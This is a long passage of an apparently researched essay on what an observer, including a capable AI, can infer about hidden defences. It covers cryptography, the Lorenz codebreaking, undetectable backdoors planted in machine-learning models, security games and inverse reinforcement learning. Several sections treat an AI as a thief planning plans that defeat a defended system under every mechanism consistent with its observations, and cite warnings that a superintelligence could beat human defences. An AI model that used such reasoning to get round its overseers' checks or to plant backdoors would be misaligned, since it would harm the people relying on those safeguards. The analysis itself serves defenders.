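If nobody enters the keypad code on camera, the record contains no information about it. Most of the secrets that protect banks and private messages stay secret only because working them out would take too long, even though an eavesdropper's record often determines them completely. Cryptography, the study of secret communication, has a precise theory of each case, and a more intelligent observer has an advantage only in the second.

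### Assuming that the enemy knows the system

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of rules for military ciphers. One of them, now called *Kerckhoffs's principle*, is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the *key*, a short secret that its users can easily change. Many people have to know a cipher's design, and replacing it is expensive. At the cold store, the owner should assume that a thief has bought the same model of lock and read its manual, and should rely only on the code.

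In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon also assumed that the enemy knows the design, calling this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic". If the enemy doesn't know the design, Shannon counts the choice of design as part of the key. If the lock could be any of eight equally likely models, hiding the model adds 3 bits to the roughly 20 bits of a six-digit code. Hiding it adds less if most shops sell the same model, and an AI that has read widely about locks may know this.

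### Perfect secrecy

Shannon treats a cipher as a set of rules, one for each key, that turn a message M into a *cryptogram* E. The eavesdropper knows the rules, the probability of each key and the probability of each message. A cipher has *perfect secrecy* if intercepting the cryptogram never changes the probability of any message:

P(M | E) = P(M)

Suppose the owner radios the inspectors every evening to say whether they should visit the next day. The owner and inspectors share a list of coin tosses, made in advance, one for each evening. If the coin came up heads, 1 means "visit" and 0 means "don't". If it came up tails, the meanings are reversed. Visits happen one day in ten, and tonight the watcher intercepts a 1. This means either heads and a visit, with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or tails and no visit, with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The chance of a visit is therefore 0.05/(0.05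 + 0.45) = 0.1, the same as before the message. No reasoner can improve on that, for the same reason that none can separate observationally equivalent mechanisms. The owner must still send a message every evening, because messages sent only before visits would reveal when the visits happen.

Perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as there are possible messages, because every message must remain possible after the watcher intercepts a cryptogram, and each key links that cryptogram to only one message. A long message therefore needs an equally long random key, which its users must never reuse. If the owner used one coin toss for two evenings, the watcher would learn whether the two instructions were the same.

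### When a record determines the key

Most ciphers use a short key for a great deal of text, so each intercepted letter gives away something about the key. Shannon measured the uncertainty that remains, which he called the *equivocation*. One of his examples is a Caesar cipher, which moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. The text starts at random inside the word "increases" and reads "creases to". This is how the uncertainty about the key falls, converted into bits:

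| Letters intercepted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits of uncertainty left | 4.7 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0 |

After four letters, only two readings are still plausible, CREA and PERN. PERN has a probability of 63 per cent, so an ideal reasoner would bet on it, but it is wrong, and the fifth letter rules it out.

The number of letters at which usually only one solution remains is the *unicity distance*. A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, according to a secret table. There are 26! possible tables, or about 2^88, so the key holds 88 bits. A letter could carry log₂ 26 = 4.7 bits if all letters were equally likely and independent, but a letter of English carries only about 1.5 bits, because so much of it is predictable. The difference, 3.2 bits, is the language's *redundancy*. If a wrong key produces more or less random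 text, the chance that N letters of it will look like English is about 2^(−3.2N). The expected number of wrong keys that still fit is then 2^(88 − 3.2N), which falls below one at

N = 88 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters

Shannon calculated almost the same figure, 27, in a different way. He put the redundancy at only about 2.3 bits, which would give 38 letters, but lowered the figure because a short text doesn't use the whole alphabet and so involves only part of the key. Shannon reports that in practice a cryptogram of 30 letters nearly always has one solution, while for one of 20 letters it is usually easy to find several. Beyond the unicity distance, an observer has enough text to determine the key in principle, at least for the letters that have occurred.

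Shannon also used the unicity distance to judge claimed solutions. A proposed key is probably right if it produces a sensible message from a text much longer than the unicity distance, but if the text is no longer than that, the solver may have read a meaning into it. The same test is useful for an AI's theory of a defended system. A theory with many adjustable parts deserves little trust if it explains only a short record, even if it fits that record well.

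Without redundancy, there may be no unicity distance. If the owner used a substitution table only to encipher random digits, every table would give an equally plausible reading, so watching would never reduce an observer's uncertainty about the key. This protection is fragile because anyone who learned what a few of the enciphered digits stood for would know part of the table.

### The Lorenz machine

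The strongest historical example of working out a mechanism by watching it is the British reconstruction of the Lorenz cipher machine, which the German army used for messages between its high command and field headquarters. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park worked out its structure in 1941 and 1942 from intercepted radio signals alone, and did not see a machine until 1945.

The Lorenz machine imitated a cipher with perfect secrecy. A teleprinter sends each letter as five signals, each 0 or 1. The machine added a key letter to each letter of the message, signal by signal, writing 0 where the two signals agreed and 1 where they differed. Adding the same key letter again restored the original letter. A long tape of random key would have made the cipher unbreakable, but both ends would have needed a copy. The Lorenz machine instead generated its key with twelve wheels, so two operators who set their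 wheels to the same positions produced the same key.

On 30 August 1941 an operator sent a message of about 4,000 letters from Athens to Vienna. The receiving operator asked for it again. Against the rules, the sender returned the wheels to the same starting positions, then retyped the message with small changes, such as shortening *Spruchnummer* ("message number") to *Spruchnr*. The eighth letter was therefore U the first time and R the second. With an invented key letter, the transmissions would have looked like this:

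| | First message | Second message |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | U = 11100 | R = 01010 |
| Key letter | 01101 | 01101 |
| Transmitted | 10001 | 00111 |

Adding the two transmitted letters gives 10110, which is also the sum of U and R, because the key cancels out. The codebreaker John Tiltman added the two cryptograms this way and guessed words in one message. A correct guess produced readable German in the other, which suggested how both messages continued. If the operator had retyped the message exactly, the sum would have been all zeros and Tiltman could not have used it. Shannon later discussed the same problem as a cipher whose key is ordinary text. Such ciphers usually have a single solution, because both texts are redundant.

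Once Tiltman had the messages, subtracting them from the cryptograms left nearly 4,000 letters of key. The mathematician Bill Tutte then tried to work out the structure of the machine that had produced it. He took the first of the five signals in each letter and wrote the sequence out in rows of equal length, looking for patterns that repeated from row to row. Rows of 574 showed many repeats, and rows of 41, a factor of 574, showed more. This suggested a wheel with 41 positions. Removing its effect left the pattern of a second wheel, with 43 positions, that sometimes stood still. Tutte's colleagues found similar pairs of wheels behind the other four signals, and two more wheels that controlled the pauses.

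The British influenced none of this, so they were strictly passive observers. But the sender's mistake gave them a natural experiment, since they could see the same key acting on two different messages. They also knew German and the teleprinter code, and suspected that the machine worked by adding a key. Tutte's step depended on the wheels being periodic. If the key had come from a random tape, Tiltman could still have read both messages, but the codebreakers could have learned nothing about the next key from the one they recovered.

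Every wheel of the Lorenz machine affected the transmissions, so we can learn little from it about parts of a defended system that stay idle, such as an alarm that has never rung.

As Kerckhoffs would have hoped, knowing the structure did not give the British the key to each message. Even when they knew the pattern of pins on every wheel, they faced about 1.6 × 10^19 combinations of starting positions. Tutte found a statistical method that tested two wheels at a time, which reduced the first step to 41 × 31 = 1,271 combinations. From 1944 the Colossus computers carried it out quickly. By then the messages were long enough to determine the starting positions, and the codebreakers needed a better method and faster machines to find them.

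### Secrets that the record already contains

Modern ciphers rely on the observer never having enough computation to find the key, even with enough data to determine it. Suppose the owner replaces the keypad with an electronic fob. The lock sends the fob a random number, the fob combines it with a secret 128-bit key to produce a 64-bit reply, and the lock opens if the reply is correct. A wrong key has 1 chance in 2^64 of giving the correct reply to any one number, so the expected number of wrong keys that fit three recorded exchanges is 2^128 × 2^(−192) = 2^(−64). Three exchanges therefore almost certainly determine the key, but trying every key at a trillion a second would take about 10^19 years.

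This protects the owner only if there is no shortcut. Cryptographers express that requirement by asking the fob to compute a *pseudorandom function*, an idea that Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali introduced in the 1980s. A tester receives either the fob or a device that answers every new number at random. The tester may send any numbers it likes and must then say which device it has. Let p be the probability that it answers "fob" when it has the fob, and r the probability that it answers "fob" when it has the random device. The function is pseudorandom if, for every efficient tester,

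|p − r| is negligible

The tester is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length n, and the difference is "negligible" if it shrinks faster than 1/n^c for every constant c.

Two things that no efficient tester can tell apart in this sense are *computationally indistinguishable*. Observationally equivalent mechanisms meet a stronger condition, because the difference is exactly zero even for a tester with unlimited time. Such a tester could, however, recognise the fob by checking whether any key fits its replies. Choosing the inputs doesn't help an efficient tester recognise the fob, although it makes ordinary automata easy to learn.

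Pseudorandom functions exist if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example, since recovering the primes from their product seems to be hard. Cryptographers assume that one-way functions exist because many attempts to reverse the leading candidates have failed.

In 1989 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used similar assumptions to show that some fairly simple machines cannot be learned efficiently from examples. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. An attacker can therefore encrypt random messages to make any number of examples, each pairing an encrypted message with its original. If an efficient program could learn to decrypt from these examples, the attacker could use it to read other people's messages. So if the cipher is secure, no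 efficient program can learn to decrypt it, even slightly better than by guessing. Kearns and Valiant showed that, for ciphers based on factoring and related problems, machines as simple as finite automata can decrypt messages if the input is suitably prepared.

Gold's result left open whether a learner could predict a machine well without finding the smallest automaton that fits. Kearns and Valiant's argument rules this out for some machines, whether the learner's model is an automaton, a neural network or anything else. Most control panels don't contain a cipher and are much easier to learn, but an owner who wants an unlearnable machine can build a cipher into it.

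### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An attacker can also use the same mathematics against a system's owner. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. A dishonest company could add a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the program's decision by slightly altering an application. The bank could test the program on thousands of ordinary applications without finding anything wrong.

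The first construction uses a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone can check with a public key. The altered program treats part of each application as a message and part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the backdoor controls the decision; otherwise the program behaves exactly like the original. If one-way functions exist, no efficient tester can find an application on which the two programs differ, however it chooses its queries. The guarantee doesn't cover unlimited queries, because an efficient tester has time for only a limited number.

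An auditor who read the altered program would find the signature check but still couldn't produce a valid signature, whereas anyone who read a combination lock's internal design would learn its code. Seeing other people's successful applications wouldn't help the auditor either, because each signature works only for its own message.

A second construction hides even the existence of the backdoor from someone who has the whole program. It applies to a type of neural network whose first layer consists of random numbers. The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data but draws those numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. If certain problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard in the worst case, no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained network. At the cold store, someone could have the alarm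 open on a bench and still be unable to tell whether it had been tampered with. However, Goldwasser and colleagues note that anyone who sees one altered input next to the original can subtract them to obtain the key, and can then use the backdoor on any other input.

The bank can protect itself without detecting anything. It could supply the random numbers itself and require proof that the company followed the training method, although this takes a lot of computation and doesn't help if the bank also relies on the company to choose the method. It could also make several copies of each application, add different random noise to each, and average the program's answers. This cancels the effect of small alterations, but only if the bank knows roughly how large they can be. Further training is less reliable, because a trainer can build a network that standard training leaves unchanged, as Goldwasser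 and colleagues prove.

### What a new idea can break

Each of these guarantees assumes that some problem is hard, and a new idea can make a hard problem easy without any new data. The history of prime testing gives an example. If n is prime, then aⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by n, for every whole number a. Most other numbers fail this test for some a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, always pass. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses this as an analogy for an AI whose predictions look the same whether all is well or someone has tampered with the sensors.

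For a long time nobody had a quick, general way to tell large Carmichael numbers from primes. The tests that appeared in the 1970s look at intermediate steps of the same calculation. For example, 2^280 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561. Since 2^280 is the square of 2^140, 2^140 would have to leave a remainder of 1 or 560 if 561 were prime. It leaves 67, so 561 is not prime. ARC's author knows of no clear case in which two distinct mechanisms produce the same result and no efficient method can tell them apart, but gives only about a 20 per cent chance that a general theorem ruling out such cases is true and strong enough to exclude sensor tampering.

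AI systems now find such ideas in cryptography. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and to find a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected a system in use. A backdoor built on a particular signature scheme would lose its guarantee if someone broke that scheme, even though the general theorem would still hold.

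In November 2026, Anthropic also reported results about lattices. They include a new attack on some lattices with extra algebraic structure, but it needs a large quantum computer and is far from practical against current standards, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its results strengthen the case for relying on them. The backdoor hidden in random numbers depends on problems about unstructured lattices being hard, so these findings, if anything, support that assumption.

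A more serious announcement followed on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that each company had discovered weaknesses in some widely used internet cryptography during tests of its unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the algorithms. They do not affect the new US standards for *post-quantum* cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both companies are withholding their methods and plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

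Two days earlier, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) had quoted the view of Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. He called the discovery new and valid and confirmed that it concerned algorithms in current use, but declined to name them or to say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. Since neither statement identifies the algorithms, outsiders cannot tell how much of today's encryption the weaknesses affect, or how badly.

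The findings show that better reasoning alone can remove the protection of secrets that rest on hard computation, though not that it will do so for all of them. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, thought that AI could hardly have become good at breaking ciphers at a better time, because the world is already replacing its public-key algorithms. He made an exception for the possibility that AI would undermine all the hard problems cryptographers rely on.

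Even if that happened, the owner's evening messages to the inspectors would stay secret, because the intercepted digits contain no information about the instructions without the list of coin tosses. The fob is more exposed, because a watcher who recorded three exchanges this year can keep them until someone finds a weakness in its function, and may then be able to calculate the key. Replacing the fob before then would protect the door, but if the owner had also encrypted messages with a similar cipher, the watcher could then read the recorded messages.

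## Acting against a defence without knowing how it works

These limits don't protect the cold store from someone who can succeed without the missing knowledge. A thief doesn't need to know whether the alarm trips at −10 °C or −8 °C if the theft never warms the air above −16 °C. The main objection to the claim that a defence is safe if observers can't identify its mechanism is that one plan may work under every mechanism that fits the record. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky appeal to plans of this kind when they warn that a superintelligence could defeat human defences.

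### One plan for many mechanisms

Control engineers have worked out when such plans exist. *Data informativity* (Van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2019) calls data *informative* for a property if every system consistent with the data has that property. For control, it adds the requirement that a single controller achieve the goal on all of those systems. Neither definition requires the data to identify the system. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (2023) points out that this makes the task a kind of robust control, in which an engineer designs one controller for a set of possible systems.

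In the store's feedback loop, for example, the gain is 0.8, and every pair of values a and b with a − 0.8b = 0.5 fits the record. For all of these pairs, a deviation halves every hour. Someone who took over the compressor and left the gain at 0.8 would keep the store cold without learning a or b.

The newcomer has less freedom to change the gain. In every store that fits the record, a = 0.5 + 0.8b, so at gain k each hour multiplies a deviation by

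0.5 + b(0.8 − k)

Deviations shrink toward zero only if this factor is between −1 and 1. If b could be any number, 0.8 is the only gain that is sure to work. If the newcomer knows from the compressor's rating that b is between 0 and 1, any gain between 0.3 and 2.3 will work.

Van Waarde and colleagues prove a general version for linear systems whose state the observer can measure without noise. If one controller of this simple kind stabilises every system that fits the data, all those systems behave identically under it. In one of their examples, the observer takes three successive readings of an unstable system with two state variables. Infinitely many systems fit the readings, but only one such controller stabilises them all. *Data Informativity under Data Perturbation* (Sasahara, 2025) extends the approach to imperfect data.

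To be sure of success, an AI needs a single controller that works on every system compatible with its observations. Suppose x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t), and the only observation starts from x = 0, which reveals nothing about a. With a controller u = Kx, a system with a = 1 needs K between −2 and 0, and one with a = −1 needs K between 0 and 2, so no single K stabilises both. Similarly, each possible code for the keypad lock has an entry that opens the door, but no single entry works for all the codes. Trying every code in turn would eventually open the door, but a lockout prevents that.

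More ambitious goals need more information. Van Waarde and colleagues show that finding the *best* controller, by a standard measure of cost, takes essentially the same data as identifying the system. If the cost at the cold store is the square of the temperature deviation plus the square of the change in compressor power, the best gain is about 0.62 for store C and 0.28 for store D. The record at gain 0.8 is enough to find a gain that keeps either store cold, but not to find the one with the lowest cost.

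The controllers that are sure to work keep the system close to behaviour the observer has already seen. A thief usually wants something that isn't in the record, such as an open door at three in the morning, and mechanisms that fit the record equally well can respond differently in that case. But some harmful plans rely only on routine behaviour. If the store admits a delivery driver every morning without checking who it is, a year of footage shows that the door opens for delivery drivers, whatever the mechanism. Owners should therefore look hardest at what their systems routinely allow.

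### Acting on a range

An adversary may need only a range rather than an exact answer. Around 1990 the economist Charles Manski showed how to calculate the range of effects consistent with a record without assuming anything about confounders.

Suppose a watcher wants to know how often a guard would come if somebody opened the store's outer door every evening. In the record, the door is open on 40 per cent of evenings, and a guard comes on 30 per cent of those, so 12 per cent of all evenings have both an open door and a guard. Nobody knows what the guard would have done on the other 60 per cent of evenings if the door had been open. The guard might never have come, or might have come every time, so the answer is between 0.12 and 0.12 + 0.60 = 0.72. In general,

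P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + 1 − P(x)

The width of this range is 1 − P(x), the share of the record in which nobody did x. A longer record lets us estimate the two ends more precisely but doesn't bring them closer together. If x never occurs in the record, the range runs from 0 to 1 and is uninformative.

An instrument can narrow the range. In the 1990s Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl used linear programming to find the narrowest range that the data allow with an instrument. For example, suppose the owner chooses delivery days by lot, and deliveries affect the guard only by opening the door. On 27 per cent of delivery evenings the door is open and a guard comes. On another 10 per cent the door is shut, so we can't tell whether a guard would have come if it had been open. The chance that a guard would come on a delivery evening if the door were open is therefore between 0.27 and 0.37.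 The same range holds for all evenings because the delivery days were chosen by lot.

If a plan is worth trying whenever the chance of meeting a guard is below a half, the adversary can decide from the second range but not from the first. Whether an unidentified quantity protects the owner depends on whether the adversary's decision changes within the range. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, calls a choice *ambiguous* when no action is at least as good as the others in every possible state of the world. No one can do better with a finite sample than a decision-maker could with unlimited data.

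Khanzadeh and colleagues measure how much error such disagreement causes. In the worst case, an observer's model will be wrong about at least half the share of interventions on which the two most divergent compatible models disagree, however much data the observer collects by watching. If two theories of the store predict different responses to 30 per cent of the things a thief might do, a watcher must expect to be wrong about at least 15 per cent of them under one theory or the other. If the theories differ only in wiring that affects none of those responses, this minimum is zero, and the watcher's ignorance of the wiring does not protect the store.

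### When compatible mechanisms disagree

Suppose a theft would gain the adversary 1 if the store has no hidden alarm and cost 20 if it has one. If the probability of an alarm is p, the average result of acting is

(1 − p) − 20p = 1 − 21p

which is positive only when p is below 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. The adversary should act only if it is more than about 95 per cent confident that there is no alarm. If the footage would be the same either way, that confidence has to come from prior knowledge.

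The owner can cheaply influence what an adversary knows. If the owner of a hundred stores hides alarms in five of them, chosen at random, an adversary that steals from any one store will on average lose slightly more than it gains. This holds even if the adversary knows that there are five alarms, as long as it can't tell which stores have them.

The AI also needs to be confident in the plan as a whole. If success depends on three independent guesses, each 95 per cent likely to be right, the plan works only 86 per cent of the time, and at these stakes it loses about 2 on average. A plan that is sure to work under every mechanism compatible with what the AI has observed avoids this problem, so it is much more dangerous than an elaborate plan whose steps are each only probable.

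All these figures depend on how much the adversary loses if it fails. If an alarm would lose it only a tenth of what the theft would gain, it can expect to gain by acting until the probability of an alarm reaches 91 per cent. Ignorance deters only an adversary with enough to lose, so an owner who relies on it has to know something about what the adversary could gain or lose, as well as what it knows.

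An adversary might also be unable to assign a probability to the alarm. Decision theorists have proposed rules for this case. Under *maximin*, the adversary chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Under *minimax regret*, it chooses the action whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest.

| Action | No alarm | Alarm | Worst outcome | Greatest regret |
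|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal | 1 | −20 | −20 | 20 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both rules favour leaving, but Manski notes that someone who follows minimax regret can often do better by choosing at random. If the adversary steals with probability q, its average regret is 20q if there is an alarm and 1 − q if there isn't. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at q = 1/21, where it is about 0.95, compared with 1 if the adversary always leaves. An adversary that reasoned this way would still steal about one time in 21, so the owner can't assume that a cautious adversary will never act.

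Critics of these rules complain that the worst cases behind minimax results are often implausible, as Opocher (2026) reports in *Producing Policy Recommendations*. Opocher suggests considering only the worst cases that are still possible given the data. This makes no difference for the hidden alarm, because the footage leaves both possibilities open.

### Defenders who expect to be watched

The store's features have been fixed so far, but an owner who expects to be watched can choose some of them again every night. Suppose a random draw each night gives a 20 per cent chance of an inspection. After watching for 100 nights, an adversary can estimate this rate with a typical error of 4 percentage points, since √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04, but it still can't tell which nights will have an inspection.

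| Nights the plan needs | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one inspection | 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% |

If the watcher would lose as much from an inspection as from the alarm, acting on even one night is a bad bet. An owner who inspected every fifth night would pay for as many visits, but a watcher would soon learn the pattern and could then count on four nights in a row without an inspection.

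*Security games* are the mathematical theory of such defences. The defender has too few guards to cover every target, so it commits to a rule for placing them randomly. The attacker watches and then chooses a target. Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used this theory to place checkpoints on the airport's entrance roads, and the US Coast Guard and Federal Air Marshals Service have also used it.

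Early models assumed that the attacker knows the defender's random rule exactly. *Security Games with Limited Surveillance* (An, Kempe and colleagues, 2012) instead gives the attacker a fixed number of observations, such as 20 days of driving past the checkpoints. The attacker starts with a prior over the possible rules, updates it by Bayes' rule, and attacks the target that looks best.

A defender can benefit when the attacker watches for longer. An and colleagues describe two targets, worth 1 and 0.99, and a defender with one guard. If the attacker watches once, it attacks whichever target it saw unguarded. The defender does best by dividing the guard's time almost equally between the targets, and loses 0.497 on average. If the attacker watches twice, it often sees the guard once at each target, concludes that they are equally well guarded, and attacks the more valuable one. The defender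 can anticipate this and guard the more valuable target about 61 per cent of the time, which reduces the average loss to 0.469.

That trick works only if the defender knows how long the attacker has watched, and An and colleagues warn that it could backfire badly if the estimate is slightly off. A defender who doesn't know can plan for an attacker with perfect knowledge of the rule. In this example the average loss is then at most about 0.4975, however long the attacker watches. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, show that this simple approach usually gives up little when the attacker's gain is the defender's loss. If the attacker has made k observations, the most that the defender could have gained by planning for exactly k is of the order of

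√(ln(mdk) / k)

where m is the number of guards and d is the number of targets that each can cover at once. The total number of targets doesn't matter.

The exceptions are defenders with many guards compared with the number of observations, and games in which the two sides value the targets differently. As an example of the first, suppose an owner has 600 stores, six of them slightly more attractive to thieves than the rest, and can guard three a night. Against a thief who knows the rule, spreading the guards evenly protects each store only 0.5 per cent of the time. But if the thief watches for just two nights and assumes the guarding rates it sees are the true ones, the owner can do better by choosing at random each night among four patterns, each covering three of the six attractive stores. The patterns can be arranged so that each of the six is guarded half the time, but over any two nights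 at least one goes unguarded both times. The thief goes there and has an even chance of meeting a guard.

Such an arrangement would probably work only on the naive thief, because a more intelligent one would suspect it. Against a capable AI, it seems safer to plan for an adversary that knows the rule. As with Kerckhoffs's principle, the owner then needs to keep only the outcome of each night's draw secret.

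The random draw must also be independent of anything the watcher can see. *Adversarial patrolling games* (2012), by Vorobeychik, An and Tambe, considers attackers who can see where a patrol is now and work out where it could go next. If one inspector serves two stores an hour's drive apart, a watcher who sees the inspector arrive at one on camera knows that the other won't be inspected for at least an hour. If an owner never inspects two nights in a row, a watcher can learn that the night after each inspection is safe. Neither arrangement reduces the average number of inspections, but both make inspections partly predictable.

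### Inferring what a defender wants

A watcher that can't identify a defence's mechanism might try to work out what the owner wants and believes, which might let it predict how the owner would respond to something new. Computer scientists call inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*. They represent the goals by a *reward function*, which gives a score to each action in each situation.

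Even complete knowledge of a perfectly rational agent's conduct doesn't determine its reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of reward functions that make given conduct optimal. That set always includes the function that scores everything at zero, because all conduct then scores the same. Doubling every score also leaves the same conduct optimal, but this is harmless because it preserves the order of preferences.

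Other ambiguities matter more. Suppose the owner sends a guard whenever the door stays open. The aim might be to protect the medicines or to satisfy an insurer who requires a visit. The owner would behave the same way in both cases until the insurer dropped the requirement. Watching the same agent in different circumstances can therefore narrow down its goals, as a change of gain did for the compressor. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that watching an agent in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount rates for future rewards, can be enough to recover its reward function up to a constant. The result applies to agents that choose at random in a particular way that favours better actions.

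People aren't this rational. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats a person as a combination of a reward function and a *planner*, the process that turns goals into actions. If the observer knows nothing about the planner, any reward function can fit any behaviour. The owner who sends the guard may want the medicines safe and choose well, may want them stolen and always pick the action that serves this aim worst, or may want nothing and send guards out of habit. Watching the owner in more situations doesn't help, because each combination can explain that behaviour too.

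Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Reversing both the goals and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, so the perverse owner is almost as simple to describe as the sensible one. The owner who acts purely from habit is simpler to describe than any realistic human, with biases and lapses. Their argument is partly informal, because the simplicity of a description depends on the language it's written in. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about how people's goals relate to their actions, and that observation alone can't supply those assumptions. People share many of them and seldom notice them. An AI trained on human writing has probably absorbed them too, and would find the perverse owner as far-fetched as we do.

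An adversary may care more about what the owner will do next than about what the owner wants. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how far an agent's past behaviour determines its choices in a new environment. They had AI systems in mind, but the mathematics applies to any agent that meets two conditions. The agent must choose whatever it expects to give the best result, and its beliefs about the effects of its decisions must be correct in the environment where it was observed.

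One of the paper's examples is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. A second drug then changes every patient's blood pressure to a level that only 40 per cent of patients had before. Among that 40 per cent, half did well on A and all did well on B. Nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent would respond at the new blood pressure, and the AI's beliefs about them could be almost anything. By the same calculation as for the guard and the open door, the AI's expected success rate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 for A and from 0.4 to 1 for B. Since the ranges overlap, an observer can't rule out either choice, even though B did better among the 40 per cent.

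In the simplest case, an observer can rule out a decision exactly when the top of its range is below the bottom of another's. If 90 per cent of patients had already had the new blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the ranges would be 0.45 to 0.55 for A and 0.9 to 1 for B, so the observer could be sure the AI wouldn't choose A.

Bellot and colleagues prove that if an agent knows something has changed but an observer can't say how, the agent's past behaviour doesn't rule out any future response. For example, an observer may have seen the owner respond to a hundred open doors. Once the owner hears of such a change, perhaps because burglars have a new method, that record alone can't show what the owner won't do. Even without a change, some beliefs can't be inferred from behaviour. Under one common definition of fairness, for instance, no amount of observed behaviour can show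 whether an AI believes its own decisions are unfair.

The ranges widen if the agent's beliefs are only roughly correct, or if its goal only correlates with the one the observer has in mind. They narrow if the observer has seen the same agent in several environments. Each time the owner deals with a false alarm or power cut on camera, the next response can become easier to predict.

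## What AI systems have inferred from watching and from testing

An AI may fail to work out a mechanism because the record lacks the answer or because the AI reasoned badly. Researchers can often tell which by giving the same record to a method that uses data well. The models in these experiments date from 2024 to mid-2026, and stronger ones have appeared since, so where bad reasoning caused the failure, the scores probably understate what AI can do now.

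### Reading examples and asking questions

Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on three kinds of black box. The first was a short program that processes a list of numbers. The second was a rule for generating strings of letters, such as some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. The third was a formula from economics for how much a consumer values a basket of goods:

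U = (Σ aᵢ xᵢʳ)^(1/r)

Here xᵢ is the quantity of good i, and the weights aᵢ and the exponent r are hidden. The box compares two baskets and reports which has the higher value.

GPT-4o read between 2 and 100 examples of a box's behaviour and was then asked to describe the mechanism. Another version of GPT-4o graded its descriptions of programs and string rules. For the formula, the researchers measured the error in GPT-4o's estimates of the hidden numbers. They also gave the same examples to Bayesian programs designed for each kind of box.

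GPT-4o began ahead of the Bayesian programs on the list programs and string rules, perhaps because of its prior knowledge. It stopped improving at about 10 examples, while the Bayesian programs kept improving. Its inference was therefore weak, because the later examples contained information that it failed to use. However, the comparison favours the Bayesian programs, because their designers gave them a set of possible mechanisms that included the true one. Human experts also examined 20 of GPT-4o's worst failures on each kind of box. They found that 17 of the 20 answers on the list programs were needlessly complicated, and that 16 of the 20 on the formula overlooked information in the examples.

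In a second experiment, GPT-4o started with 10 examples and then had 5 to 50 rounds of queries, in which it could choose an input or check a guess. This time it kept improving. One box generated strings of some number of As, the same number of Bs and twice as many Cs. GPT-4o supposed from the examples that the numbers of As and Bs could differ. When the box rejected strings with unequal numbers, GPT-4o corrected its rule.

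Geng and colleagues tested whether queries help because they produce better data or because the model has to think about what to ask. They gave GPT-4o the queries and answers from its own earlier sessions to read, without the analysis that had accompanied them. It did worse than in the live sessions on all three kinds of box. The Bayesian programs also didn't consistently learn more from GPT-4o's queries than from random examples. Much of the benefit therefore came from forming a hypothesis and testing it. When GPT-4o could stop every five queries to analyse the data, its score on string rules rose from 24.1 to 34.7 out of 100.

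The string rules are a partial exception, because queries could also show that a rule forbids a string, while the examples contained only strings that the rule allows.

GPT-4o's "passive" record also held much more information than a camera's would. The researchers drew the inputs to the list programs and the formula at random, so the examples were like the results of a randomised experiment that somebody else had run. Inputs to a defended system seldom vary so much. The cold store's keypad receives the same code every day, so a watcher would lack information that GPT-4o had but failed to use.

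Geng and colleagues repeated the tests with three other models. One, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, showed signs of continuing to learn from additional examples. Its overall results were not much better, but these signs suggest that the plateau at 10 examples is not a fixed limit of language models.

### Correct predictions without the causes

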